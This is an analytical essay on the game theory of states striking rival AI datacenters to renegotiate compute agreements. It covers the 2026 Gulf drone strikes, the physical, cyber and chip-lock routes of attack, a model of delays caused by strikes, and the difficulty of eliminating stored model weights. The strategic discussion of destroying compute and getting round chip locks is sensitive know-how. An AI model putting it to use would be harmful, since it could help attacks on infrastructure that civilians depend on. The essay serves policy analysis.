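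The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that this holds for war in general. He considered two states dividing a prize worth 1. State A would win a war, and with it the whole prize, with probability p. War would cost the two states c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>. State A expects p − c<sub>A</sub> from fighting and will accept any larger share. State B expects 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub>, so it will let A have anything less than p + c<sub>B</sub>. Since both costs are positive, there is always a range of agreements that both prefer to war. The result requires a divisible prize and states that don't enjoy gambling. Fearon concludes that explaining a war requires showing why the parties failed to reach one of these agreements, not just that the attacker expected to profit.

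Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces the study of war as bargaining to the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that most "conflict situations are essentially bargaining situations". Schelling distinguished brute force, which takes or destroys something whatever the opponent decides, from coercion, which depends on harm that the opponent can still avoid by giving way. A threat to bomb an intact datacenter gives its owner a reason to make concessions for as long as the threat lasts, but the attacker loses that leverage once it destroys the datacenter.

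Suppose the rival could bind itself to strike if the talks failed. Its fallback value would then be 5 − 8 = −3, since it would lose 8 by striking, and the leader's would be 15. Under the formula, the rival would get 50 + (−3 − 15)/2 = 41. If the threat secured this deal without a strike, both sides would do better than if the rival actually attacked. The rival would gain 6 over the original agreement instead of 2, and the leader would keep 59 instead of 55.

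But the threat helps the rival only if the leader believes it. If talks had failed for good, a strike would cut the rival's payoff from 10 to −3, so the rival would prefer not to strike. Nash avoided this problem in 1953 by assuming that the parties had to carry out their threats. Later economists have tried to drop that assumption. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) extends the theory to parties that deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts, and finds enforcement much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-time setting.

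In the example too, the rival would have a reason to attack if it expected another round of talks after the strike, because it could end up with 37 instead of 35. The leader might still doubt that a government would start a war for a gain of 2. Attacking would prove that the rival was serious, and might make a later threat to destroy rebuilt datacenters more convincing. But it would also use up much of the rival's leverage, because the leader would have only 15 left to lose instead of 40.

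### Private information and secret weapons

Fearon found two main reasons why rational states might fight despite having better options. One is private information. A government knows things about its forces and willingness to fight that the other side doesn't, and it often has reason to lie about them.

Suppose the rival has found a weakness in the leader's defences and puts the chance of a successful strike at 95 percent. Its expected gain from attacking is 9.5 − 8 = 1.5. The leader doesn't know about the weakness and puts the chance at 50 percent, which would give the rival an expected loss of 3. The leader therefore treats the threat as a bluff and refuses to improve its offer. The rival attacks, although the leader would have conceded 2 points if it had known about the weakness.

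The rival can't solve this just by telling the leader that its plan would work, because a state with no such plan would say the same. In Fearon's model, when one state can make claims about its strength or resolve without sacrificing or risking anything, the other makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war stays the same. To be believed, a state has to do something that a weaker or less determined one would avoid, such as mobilising troops or staking its leaders' reputation on a public promise. But a visible mobilisation would warn the target of a surprise attack.

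Japan faced this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, and conceded little over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. Most historians who have studied the case closely think the Japanese government would have compromised if Russia had been willing to. But the Russians had no reason to trust Japan's claims, and explaining the war plan could have ruined it.

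Other weapons share this weakness. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, use the term "clandestine capabilities" for military assets that work only while they remain secret. If a government reveals one, its adversary may find a countermeasure, but an adversary that doesn't know about the capability can't take it into account when deciding what to concede. *Conceal or Reveal?* argues that states have more reason to reveal such assets than is commonly thought. In a long peacetime competition, they are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it, or if they doubt that the adversary could counter it. A government can also choose how much to show. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, examines how the United States gained an advantage by revealing certain programmes, including the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft.

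In the example, suppose the rival proves its claim by showing the leader the weakness. The leader repairs part of it, which lowers a strike's chance of success from 95 to 60 percent. The expected gain from a strike is now 6 − 8 = −2, so the rival's threat is no longer credible. A state in this position can use its capability or keep it in reserve, but it can't gain much by bargaining with it.

The problem is probably worse for cyber capabilities than for missiles. A defender can often fix a digital weakness soon after learning about it, but can't quickly protect every large datacenter from missiles it already knows about. A government relying on missiles could therefore threaten openly and hope never to attack, while one relying on a secret digital weakness would have more reason to strike without warning, particularly if it expected the other side to find the weakness soon.

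MACD should reduce this danger, since each side would know how the other could destroy its datacenters and neither would have to stage a demonstration to be believed. The danger would come from a secret way to escape retaliation, such as disabling the locks on one's own chips. A state that revealed this ability would lose it as soon as inspectors replaced the locks. It therefore could not use the ability in negotiations and might be tempted to use it in a strike.

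It is less clear how often private information about military strength causes wars. If it often did, Fearon argues, the records of international crises should show leaders becoming more pessimistic about their own chances when an opponent refused to back down. He knew of no clear example, although leaders often revised their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. Disagreements about strength may come more often from leaders simply misjudging a complicated situation. Governments could easily make such errors when estimating the effects of an unprecedented attack on AI infrastructure.

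Better information doesn't always prevent war either. Powell points to Britain in the 1930s, when uncertainty about Hitler's aims encouraged the government to make concessions. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, the government became more certain about those aims and more willing to fight. Powell explains cases like this mainly by looking at agreements that states can't trust each other to keep.

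### Promises that lose their force

Fearon's other explanation for war is the commitment problem. Two states may be unable to make an agreement that both prefer to fighting, because at least one of them would later have a reason to break it and no higher authority could enforce it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

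In the example of the leader and the rival, assume the prize is spread evenly over ten years. The leader agrees to give the rival 41 percent of the prize instead of 35. But within a year, the leader will have moved its datacenters and strengthened their defences so that a strike is no longer practical, and it can then go back to offering 35 percent. The rival would receive 4.1 percent of the total prize in the first year and 31.5 percent over the other nine. That adds up to 35.6 percent, less than the 37 percent it could get by striking now, if the terms it won that way lasted.

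The leader could still prevent the attack by making larger concessions while the rival was strong. If it gave the rival 6 of the 10 available in the first year, followed by 35 percent a year, the total would be 37.5. But if the rival could strike only within the next month, the leader could not concede enough in that time. One month's benefits are worth about 0.8, so even if the leader gave up all of them, the rival would expect only about 35.5 in total and would attack.

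Powell shows that several apparently different causes of war work in this way. War can break out when the amount one side could secure by fighting is about to grow by more than the surplus the two would save by keeping the peace. The weaker side would like to keep the peace by making concessions now, but it can't credibly promise to continue them once it is stronger. In his model of preventive war, fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, and the weaker side's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. If the states care enough about the future, they fight when Δ(1 − d) > d. The chance of winning therefore has to shift by more than 25 percentage points if war would destroy 20 percent of the prize, but by only about 5.3 points if war would destroy 5 percent.

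MACD aims to let states destroy each other's datacenters with little bloodshed, but the less damage an attack does to everything else, the smaller the change in power needed to provoke it. AI could produce large changes quickly. A state might make an algorithmic breakthrough, finish a group of datacenters or close a gap in its defences within months. Fearon stresses that a declining state may go to war because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect its opponent to attack.

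Waiting is also dangerous if the side that strikes first gains a large advantage. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight, but who can't promise not to shoot each other in the back. The prospect of future cooperation doesn't help much, because whoever is shot won't live to benefit from it. Powell treats this as another shift in power, since a state that decides to negotiate gives its opponent the chance to attack first. The same threshold applies in his model. If war would destroy 20 percent of the prize, no peaceful division is stable when striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

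Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but they did not conclude that war was inevitable whatever settlement they reached. He thinks these advantages more often leave states with fewer acceptable agreements, which makes secrecy and misjudgement more dangerous. Similarly, datacenters' vulnerability to a first strike would make a crisis worse but would not necessarily start one.

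The leader could try to make its promises credible by giving up some of its power immediately. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to transfer or limit the sources of its new strength, since this can prevent an attack. This approach suits compute, because inspectors can count chips and watch their destruction, but not model weights, because a state can hand over one copy and keep another.

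Handing chips to the rival would create a different problem, because compute is a source of power as well as part of what the two sides are bargaining over. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin apparently wanted in order to defend Leningrad. The Finns feared he would use the advantage to demand more, and the two countries went to war. If the side that is ahead gave up chips, it could likewise face a stronger rival making new demands.

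Such concessions don't always lead to war. Powell, drawing on another model by Fearon, explains that states can keep adjusting their agreement peacefully if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. War can follow when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts the balance suddenly. In his model, the shift must again be at least d/(1 − d), or 25 percentage points if war would destroy 20 percent of the prize. A few thousand chips out of millions would normally change little. But if a state believed that a certain amount of compute would let it build superintelligence, the last chips needed to reach that amount could be worth fighting over.

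Another of Powell's explanations for war is that a state may attack because keeping the peace is expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could "drive us to war" or lead to dictatorship. Guards, inspectors and idle reserves would make a compute agreement expensive too. But this expense is a better reason to eliminate a rival's AI programme than to strike and then negotiate, because a new agreement would also need guards and inspectors.

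The other explanation concerns domestic politics. The calculations above treat each state as a single decision-maker, but the people who order a strike may not suffer most of the resulting losses. A government might attack even if the country would end up worse off, as long as victory made the government more likely to stay in power. Its domestic opponents would be better off promising to protect the government's interests in return for peace, but the government couldn't count on them to keep that promise after taking office.

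An attacker that got its new agreement would face a commitment problem. The leader would have accepted worse terms because it had lost its datacenters. As it rebuilt them, its fallback value would rise, and it would have a reason to demand the old terms again. It could also point out that the attacker had broken the previous agreement. If the attacker's gain of 10 were spread evenly over ten years and the leader recovered its old position after four, the attacker would gain only 4, less than the 8 it lost by striking. The new terms would have to last eight years for it to break even.

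## What it takes to destroy datacenters and how long the damage lasts

How long an attacker could keep its better terms would depend largely on how quickly the victim regained its compute. If the attack cut off a datacenter's electricity or corrupted its software, the owner might have the site running again within days. If it destroyed the chips, the owner would have to obtain new ones and find somewhere to install them.

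An attack can destroy a datacenter's chips or only disrupt their use, leaving them intact but unusable. Many attacks would do both. For example, a fire can ruin the machines in one hall and leave the next hall needing only power and a new roof. The attacker would find it hard to tell from outside how much of each it had caused, which matters if it plans to use the damage as leverage in negotiations.

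### The Gulf strikes of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit datacenters in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli strikes. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank study of protecting American AI infrastructure, describes this as the first publicly confirmed military attack on datacenters capable of running AI. Iranian state media said the strikes were meant to find out whether the sites supported American military and intelligence work.

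AWS said that drones "directly struck" two datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and that another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. It listed structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). 404 Media initially counted about 60 AWS services down in the region. Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reported that the outages affected banking and payments. AWS began repairs within days but expected recovery to be "prolonged given the nature of the physical damage involved", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

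The outage was so wide because the strikes hit datacenters that were meant to back each other up. Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", separate datacenters that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE region at the same time and impaired one in Bahrain. Customers who had spread their systems across the zones of one region were prepared to lose only one of them. An attacker can hit several zones at once, which accidents rarely do.

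A few drones can therefore put a commercial datacenter out of action, and even a near miss may be enough. But the reports describe lost services, and a service can fail while most of the chips behind it survive. Iran also attacked only a handful of sites near its own territory. A state trying to change the terms of a compute agreement would have to do lasting damage to much of a great power's computing capacity, probably on that power's own territory and against its air defences.

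### Physical attack, cyber attack and withheld messages

A state could attack its rival's compute with weapons or through computer networks. Under a deal like Plan A's, it could also withhold the continue messages that the rival's chips need. The table gives a rough comparison of these three methods.

| Route | Reach | Speed | Reversibility | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical attack | Sites within range of the attacker's weapons or agents | Minutes to days once it begins | Low if it destroys chips, since factories must replace them | Usually easy for missiles, harder for saboteurs |
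| Cyber attack | Any sites that share a weakness the attacker can use | Months or years of preparation, then possibly minutes | High in most cases, lower if equipment breaks | Slower and easier to dispute |
| Withheld continue messages | Every chip with a working lock | As soon as the last message expires | Complete, if the messages resume | Immediate |

Physical attack is the surest way to destroy chips. An attacker could use missiles, aircraft, drones, saboteurs or, at Plan A's foreign sites, troops. Distance, air defences and the number of sites all make this harder. An attacker with an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of 40 sites would destroy 38 on average, but its chance of destroying all 40 would be 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent. For an 80 percent chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.4 percent chance at each site.

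The attacker might be content with 38. But in practice, the chances of success at different sites aren't independent. If the defender gets early warning, or has better air defences than the attacker believed, the attack could fail at many sites at once.

An attacker could stop datacenters by cutting off their power instead of bombing their chips. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the MAIM argument by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes strikes on energy infrastructure as well as on compute. Strikes on the power supply could stop many chips with fewer attacks, but the damage to compute would be less lasting because the chips would remain intact. They would also harm civilians more, since homes and hospitals on the same supply would lose power.

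A cyber attack can reach targets overseas without an air force, and a single flaw in widely used software could give attackers access to many sites at once. But getting in can take years. In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported with high confidence that China had kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years, according to the American Security Project. CISA said the aim was to disrupt essential services in a conflict over Taiwan. The FBI identified about 200 organisations that the hackers, part of a group known as Volt Typhoon, had compromised. This is good evidence that a state can gain access in peacetime and keep it for later use, but weaker evidence of what would happen if it used that access, because the hackers had not yet tried to shut the networks down.

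Cyber attacks usually disrupt datacenters rather than destroy them. They can erase data or stop machines, but an owner with good backups and spare equipment can recover. In 2024 hackers linked to Ukraine's security service claimed to have all but destroyed a datacenter used by Russian military, energy and telecommunications operators. The American Security Project cites this as a sign that hackers increasingly aim at destruction. However, the claim needs caution because it comes from one side in a war, and erasing a datacenter's data does not necessarily destroy its processors. Attackers can also break equipment by interfering with the systems that control it, but this requires detailed knowledge of the particular site, which makes such attacks harder to repeat across many sites.

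### Why a cyber capability may work only once

Many cyber attacks rely on a flaw that the defender hasn't discovered. Using the flaw in an attack or revealing it in a threat exposes it, and the defender can then fix it and warn other operators. Missiles differ because one successful strike doesn't stop the next from working in the same way.

An unused capability also won't last indefinitely, because the defender may install a routine update or replace old equipment and close the gap without knowing it existed. The attacker often can't be sure its method still works, since testing it on the real target could reveal it. The attacker therefore has some reason to act soon, and to use all its access at once instead of trying one site and waiting to see how the victim responds.

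Repeated attacks would also make the remaining targets harder to reach. Companies could disconnect their most sensitive clusters from outside networks, limit what each employee can access and screen staff more carefully. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyber attack and other sabotage, governments could deter one another only by threatening ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Better cyber defence, which normally improves stability, would reduce it here by removing the responses that come before bombing.

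Secrecy is less useful in a bargaining strike than in ordinary sabotage. Training an AI model is unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so a damaged training run can look like bad luck. According to the original MAIM paper, as quoted by Data Center Dynamics, this uncertainty provides "cover to many cyberattacks". That cover helps if a government only wants to slow its rival down. To win concessions, however, it has to make the rival understand who caused the damage and what would stop the attacks, so it would lose its anonymity when it opened negotiations.

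Withholding continue messages avoids that difficulty, because only one party could have stopped sending them. It also suits coercion better than bombing does, because a state that has switched off its rival's chips can offer to switch them back on. That offer might be worth more to the victim than any promise from an attacker that had destroyed the chips.

But the victim's loss wouldn't be permanent. If its engineers found a way round the locks, it would regain all of its compute at once, along with its old bargaining position. The messages would have no effect on older chips without locks or on undeclared chips. The victim could also stop sending messages of its own. A state that expected its rival to defeat the locks might destroy the chips while they were idle, even though it could then no longer offer to unlock them.

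### What tests of AI hackers show

AI may make cyber capabilities less scarce. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tests AI systems on cyber ranges. These are simulated networks in which an attacker has to complete a chain of steps, such as getting into one machine, finding credentials there and using them to reach the next. AISI's 2026 results indicate that some of the newest models can carry out long attacks on these networks without a person directing each step.

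If that skill carries over to real networks, a state could search many systems at once for new weaknesses to replace those its rival had repaired, which would make a cyber capability less of a single-use weapon. But the defender could use similar models to find and repair the same flaws first. A state with more compute could run more of these models for attack or defence, so destroying a rival's datacenters might also weaken its defence against the next attack.

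A simulated network gives only limited evidence about an attack on datacenters. Its designers know that a route through it exists, whereas a real network may have none. Defenders of a real network can notice an intruder, cut connections and call in help, and an attacker that sets off an alarm may lose access that took years to obtain. A model that fails in a simulation can also start again, but a state planning a surprise attack can't.

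An attacker who took over a company's entire office network would still be some way from breaking its chips. The computers that run power and cooling equipment differ from site to site, and engineers can often operate the equipment by hand. Success against one network also doesn't show that an AI system could disable dozens of well-guarded sites in the same hour and keep them out of action. AISI's tests are better evidence that intrusion is becoming easier than that a state could now destroy its rival's compute by cyber attack.

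### What CNAS recommends

American policy analysts have begun to discuss these routes openly. In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. The paper examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks, could affect competition between the United States and China.

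TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presents the study as a call for air strikes, but the passages it quotes are more guarded. They describe how a state that had fallen behind might "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" by infiltration or cyber attack, which Stokes thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. They list missiles and bombs last, as "the most dangerous" option and the most likely to escalate.

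Stokes does recommend preparing for the possibility that China gets there first. At an event to present the study, he said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese datacenters. He was advising them to plan for such strikes, not to carry them out now.

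Stokes describes a race without a compute agreement, in which a state would attack to keep its rival from gaining a decisive technology rather than to bargain. But planning for such an attack would produce much of the knowledge needed for an opportunistic one, and a foreign government has no reliable way to tell the two purposes apart. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an opinion article in a Chinese state-run newspaper, called talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and stressed that both countries have nuclear weapons. The article doesn't determine what Beijing would do, but it suggests that a Chinese government would find it hard to present an attack on its datacenters to the public as a limited measure to be followed by talks.

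### A model of strikes on American and Chinese compute

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how far such attacks would set back either country. It starts with the amount of "effective compute" needed to reach a given level of AI. Effective compute combines the physical chips with the efficiency of the algorithms that run on them, so a new method that halves the operations needed for a given result doubles the effective compute of the same chips. The model takes these amounts from the AI Futures Project's estimates for an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers and for superintelligence.

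The modeller takes the growth of the world's compute from a forecast by Romeo Dean, and each country's share and the distribution of its chips among large clusters from data by the research organisation Epoch AI. Because the data on China are thin, the modeller uses a separate estimate that China has about 14 percent of the world's AI compute. The modeller then assumes that tighter controls on imports, smuggling and remote access reduce this to 9 percent by the time of the strike. Software progress follows another AI Futures Project model, in which more compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms. A strike removes chips from the forecast, and the delay is the extra time the victim then needs to reach the target.

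The modeller varies the share of compute destroyed, whether the attacker also hits chip production, and whether it attacks once or continues.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, datacenters only | 50 to 90 percent of existing compute | Very little delay |
| Minimal, chip production only | The plants that make and package advanced chips | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the strike comes early |
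| Medium | Existing compute and chip production together | A similar peak, but later strikes remain effective |
| Maximal | The same, then 90 percent of new compute every month | The longest delay |

Destroying 90 percent of a country's chips does so little because most of its future compute doesn't exist yet. Suppose a country's stock is 1 today and would triple every year, reaching 3<sup>t</sup> after *t* years. If an attacker destroys 0.9 of the present stock and planned deliveries continue, the country will have 3<sup>t</sup> − 0.9 instead. It regains its original stock when 3<sup>t</sup> equals 1.9, after about seven months. After two years it has 8.1 instead of 9, which puts it only about five weeks behind schedule. The tripling is an illustration, but any fast growth gives a similar result because the loss stays fixed while the stock grows.

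An attack on chip production leaves existing datacenters intact but prevents growth in compute. The modeller thinks destroying a small number of plants could remove more than 90 percent of the compute expected over the following years. But the effect is largest while AI is still immature, when governments have little evidence that it is dangerous enough to justify a war. By the time they have that evidence, the victim may already have installed most of the chips it needs.

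Combining the two attacks partly solves this problem for the attacker. Once most of the existing chips are gone, the victim depends on new ones, so losing the factories matters even late in the race. In the maximal scenario, if the attack on production removed 90 percent of new chips and later attacks destroyed 90 percent of the rest, only 1 percent of the planned additions would survive. Research slows more sharply as the remaining compute approaches zero, so destroying the last few percent does the most damage.

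Yet an attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by no more than three years in any of the scenarios. For attacks across a wider range of dates, the modeller suggests assuming a delay of roughly one to five years. The delays are limited mostly because the AI Futures Project expects AI systems to speed up AI research a great deal, so even a small surviving stock of chips would soon yield large gains in software efficiency. If the speedup is smaller than expected, the victim would depend more on hardware and the delay would be longer.

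The results also depend on the victim being determined to keep racing and willing to pay for it. Private investors and their insurers might not want to finance a new datacenter after an enemy had bombed the last one, so the government would have to step in. Money might not be enough, because new chips also need electricity. The American Security Project reports that, as of May 2026, power shortages had already held up an estimated 60 percent of the datacenter capacity planned for 2027. But a destroyed site may keep its connection to the grid, and a government at war could give AI priority for electricity.

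### Giving the surviving chips to one laboratory

A victim can also put its remaining compute to better use. Normally, many companies share a country's AI chips and use a lot of them to serve customers. After an attack, the government could take control of the chips and assign them to the leading laboratory. In the model, that laboratory gets nine-tenths of all surviving and future compute and uses all of it for AI research. Before the attack, customers used about 37 percent of the laboratory's compute.

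Suppose the leading laboratory has a quarter of the country's compute and uses 63 percent of that for research, or about 16 percent of the national total. If an attack destroys 80 percent of the country's compute and the government gives the laboratory nine-tenths of what remains, the laboratory has 18 percent of the original total for research, slightly more than before the attack. If the attack destroys 90 percent and the laboratory gets the same share of the remainder, it has 9 percent, a little over half of what it had before.

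In the model, centralising resources almost offsets the effect of a medium attack on the victim's leading project. After a minimal attack, that project can end up ahead of where it would otherwise have been, because the attack prompts the government to concentrate resources in a way it might never have done in peacetime. The modeller's example is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that frightens the US government into nationalising AI compute.

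This probably overstates how easy the transfer would be. The surviving chips would be scattered over many smaller sites, and it is harder to train one large model across distant sites. Scattered chips are more useful for separate experiments, or for running many copies of an existing model if the state still has its weights. Taking chips from customers would also harm the economy, and the harm would grow as the economy came to depend more on AI. A government might accept that harm in a race for superintelligence, but not if it expected a new agreement within weeks.

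### How many sites an attacker would have to hit

The model's conservative estimate is that a serious attack on either country would involve several dozen targets, and a single target might contain several buildings that an attacker would have to destroy separately. An attack on that scale on the mainland of a nuclear power would look like the beginning of a general war, which undermines the case for using a strike to bargain. That case would be stronger if destroying a handful of datacenters could delay a rival for years, because the attacker could then call the strike a limited action, offer talks at once and make full retaliation harder to justify.

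China would face the harder task because it would have to destroy many more sites than the United States would, with armed forces less able to operate far from home. Its own AI industry relies heavily on Nvidia chips, both legal and smuggled, so an attack on America's suppliers would hurt China too. If the United States retaliated in kind, China could end up further behind than before. In the bargaining example, the weaker state had the most to gain from reducing its rival's fallback value, but based on the model, it may also be the least able to do so.

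The modeller nonetheless thinks the threat could be useful. China might use its ability to strike to obtain mutual inspections, which would make it harder for the United States to run secret projects. A third nuclear power with no AI industry might threaten both China and the United States to gain time to negotiate. Neither could retaliate by striking that country's datacenters, because it would have none.

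An attack would also reduce the value of the delay it caused. The victim would probably move its AI work into protected military facilities and prioritise systems useful for defence or revenge. If the attacker used the delay to impose a monitoring system by force, the victim would have strong reasons to evade it.

### How an agreement changes the calculation

The model describes a race in which compute grows as fast as factories and money allow. A compute agreement would remove much of that growth, so the damage would last longer. The table below applies the same arithmetic as before to several growth rates. In each case, an attacker destroys 90 percent of the stock once and leaves the factories intact. The last row assumes a fixed cap, with factories producing a fifth of the stock each year to replace worn-out chips.

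| Planned growth of the stock | Time to regain the old stock | Share of the planned stock after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year, as in Plan A's first years | 5 months | 96 percent |
| Threefold a year | 7 months | 90 percent |
| 1.6-fold a year, the middle of Plan A's range for its later years | 16 months | 65 percent |
| None, with a fifth of the stock produced each year | 4½ years | 50 percent |

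These figures leave out wear on the surviving chips and any increase in production after the attack. The cap would end with the agreement, so the victim could expand its factories, but building a chip plant takes years. If the Council had kept yearly production low for a long time before the attack, as MIRI's draft would allow, the industry would have less capacity to rebuild. Destroying a datacenter therefore gives an attacker more leverage under a freeze than during a rapid build-up.

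Whether the factories can be destroyed also matters more under a fixed cap than in a fast race. In a fast race, a late attack on chip production has little effect unless the attacker also destroys the existing chips. Under a fixed cap, if an attacker destroyed the factories and 90 percent of the existing chips, the victim would have a tenth of its compute until it rebuilt its chip industry. Plan A deliberately leaves factories open to destruction to make it harder for a violator to recover from punishment, but this makes it just as hard for an innocent victim to recover from an attack.

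The register in MIRI's draft agreement would also show the attacker where its rival's declared chips are, which it would otherwise have to estimate. The number of sites it had to hit would depend on how far the parties had concentrated their chips.

After a strike, a country under an agreement could convert its surviving chips from ordinary use to research, but this would make up for less of the loss than it may seem to. Suppose the deal allows only 5 percent of the country's compute to go to AI research, and the strike destroys 90 percent of its chips. The country could devote the remaining 10 percent entirely to research and have twice as much research compute as the day before. But if it had left the agreement undamaged, it could have devoted all 100 percent to research. For the terms of a new deal, the relevant loss is therefore nine-tenths of its capacity.

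Better algorithms help the victim less in bargaining than in the model, for a similar reason. On the historical trend cited in MIRI's draft, algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so a state with a tenth of its former chips could match its old capability in a little over two years. But the attacker would probably benefit from most of the same advances, so the victim would get closer to superintelligence without closing its gap with the attacker, which is what the bargaining formula depends on.

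How much a delay is worth to the attacker depends on what it expects AI to do in the meantime. In the earlier worked example, if a three-year delay brought three years of better terms, the attacker would gain 3 and lose 8. But a government might consider the delay decisive if it expected to reach superintelligence within those three years while its rival could not. It would then have little interest in a new agreement, and might offer talks mainly to keep the victim from retaliating before it reached superintelligence.

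An attacker that did want an agreement could try to make the damage last through the new terms, for example with a lower cap on the victim's compute. The victim would be most likely to accept such a cap soon after the attack, when it had few chips and no quick way to replace them. To enforce the cap later, the attacker would have to be able to attack again. That would bring it close to the model's maximal scenario, in which the attacker destroys new datacenters as fast as the victim builds them. The modeller expects that scenario to make it much harder to sue for peace.

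## Why stored model weights are hard to eliminate

Unlike destroyed chips, lost weights are easy to replace from any surviving copy. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte, or two terabytes at two bytes each. Either version is small enough to fit on a portable drive, and the larger one takes about 27 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

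To eliminate a model, an attacker has to destroy every copy of its weights. Destroying 38 of 40 datacenters of equal capacity would leave the owner with a twentieth of its compute. But if the attacker destroyed 38 of 40 copies of a model, the owner would still have the whole model and could replace the other 38 within a day or two.

### The odds of destroying every copy

Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each copy, independently of the others. The chance of eliminating all *n* copies is then 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 60 percent for ten copies and 36 percent for twenty.

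Ninety-five percent is generous, because a drive in a safe doesn't have the size or power use that makes a datacenter easy to find. If the attacker had an 80 percent chance of knowing about each copy, and a 95 percent chance of destroying each one it knew about, it would have a 76 percent chance of destroying any given copy and about a 6 percent chance of destroying all ten.

The attacker would also find it hard to tell whether it had succeeded. Satellite pictures can show a burnt-out datacenter, but nothing can show that every copy of the weights is gone. The owner could claim to have a hidden copy whether or not it had one, and could prove a true claim by running the model on questions the attacker chose. An owner that refused might have lost the weights, or might not want to reveal that it still had working chips. In new talks, the attacker would probably have to assume that the weights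 had survived.

### How copies can fail together

In practice, copies are rarely independent. If one agency keeps them all, a single disloyal administrator may be able to reach every one. If they share a building, one fire can destroy them. If the owner has encrypted all twenty with the same key, losing that key makes them useless, even though the drives are undamaged.

Let *q* be the chance that one event of this kind eliminates every copy. The chance of total loss is then *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>. If *q* is 10 percent, the chance of total loss is about 42 percent with twenty copies and still 10.5 percent with a hundred. Beyond a certain point, the owner therefore gains more by separating its copies than by making new ones.

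A shared equipment supplier can also link sites that look separate. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that Chinese components could give Beijing a hidden means of surveillance or sabotage inside American AI datacenters. A compromised supplier could create the same risk at every storage site it equipped. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) include a separate supply chain for each compartment in their strictest level of security. The precaution is meant to prevent the theft of research methods, but it would also keep one compromised supplier from disabling every backup.

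The owner can split the key into shares so that, for example, any three of five holders can reconstruct it. Suppose an attack has a 20 percent chance of eliminating each share. The owner loses the key only if at least three shares are eliminated, which has a probability of about 6 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single key in one place. A thief with a 20 percent chance of stealing each share would also need three, and so would also have about a 6 percent chance of getting the key. Splitting the key therefore reduces the risk of both loss and theft, but these figures assume that each share is lost or stolen independently, which would not be true if all five holders worked in the same office.

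Backups also go out of date. To keep them current, the owner has to deliver each new model to every storage site, and each delivery gives a foreign intelligence service another chance to find the site. An agreement that slowed AI development would make the sites easier to hide, since a stored model would stay close to the frontier for longer and the owner could make fewer deliveries.

### More copies are easier to steal

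An attacker must destroy every copy of a model to eliminate it, but a thief needs only one copy. The table uses the same 95 percent chance of destroying each copy and adds an assumed 2 percent chance that a thief obtains any given copy. Both chances are treated as independent from copy to copy.

| Copies | Chance that an attacker destroys all of them | Chance that a thief obtains at least one |
|---|---|---|
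| 1 | 95 percent | 2 percent |
| 5 | 77 percent | 10 percent |
| 10 | 60 percent | 18 percent |
| 20 | 36 percent | 33 percent |
| 50 | 8 percent | 64 percent |

Most advice on protecting weights is about preventing theft, and it recommends keeping fewer copies. RAND (2024) urged AI companies to gather all copies of their weights on a limited number of monitored systems and to let fewer people use them. It found that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly. It also judged that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable states, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop, or until about 2029, when the deal begins in Plan A's scenario.

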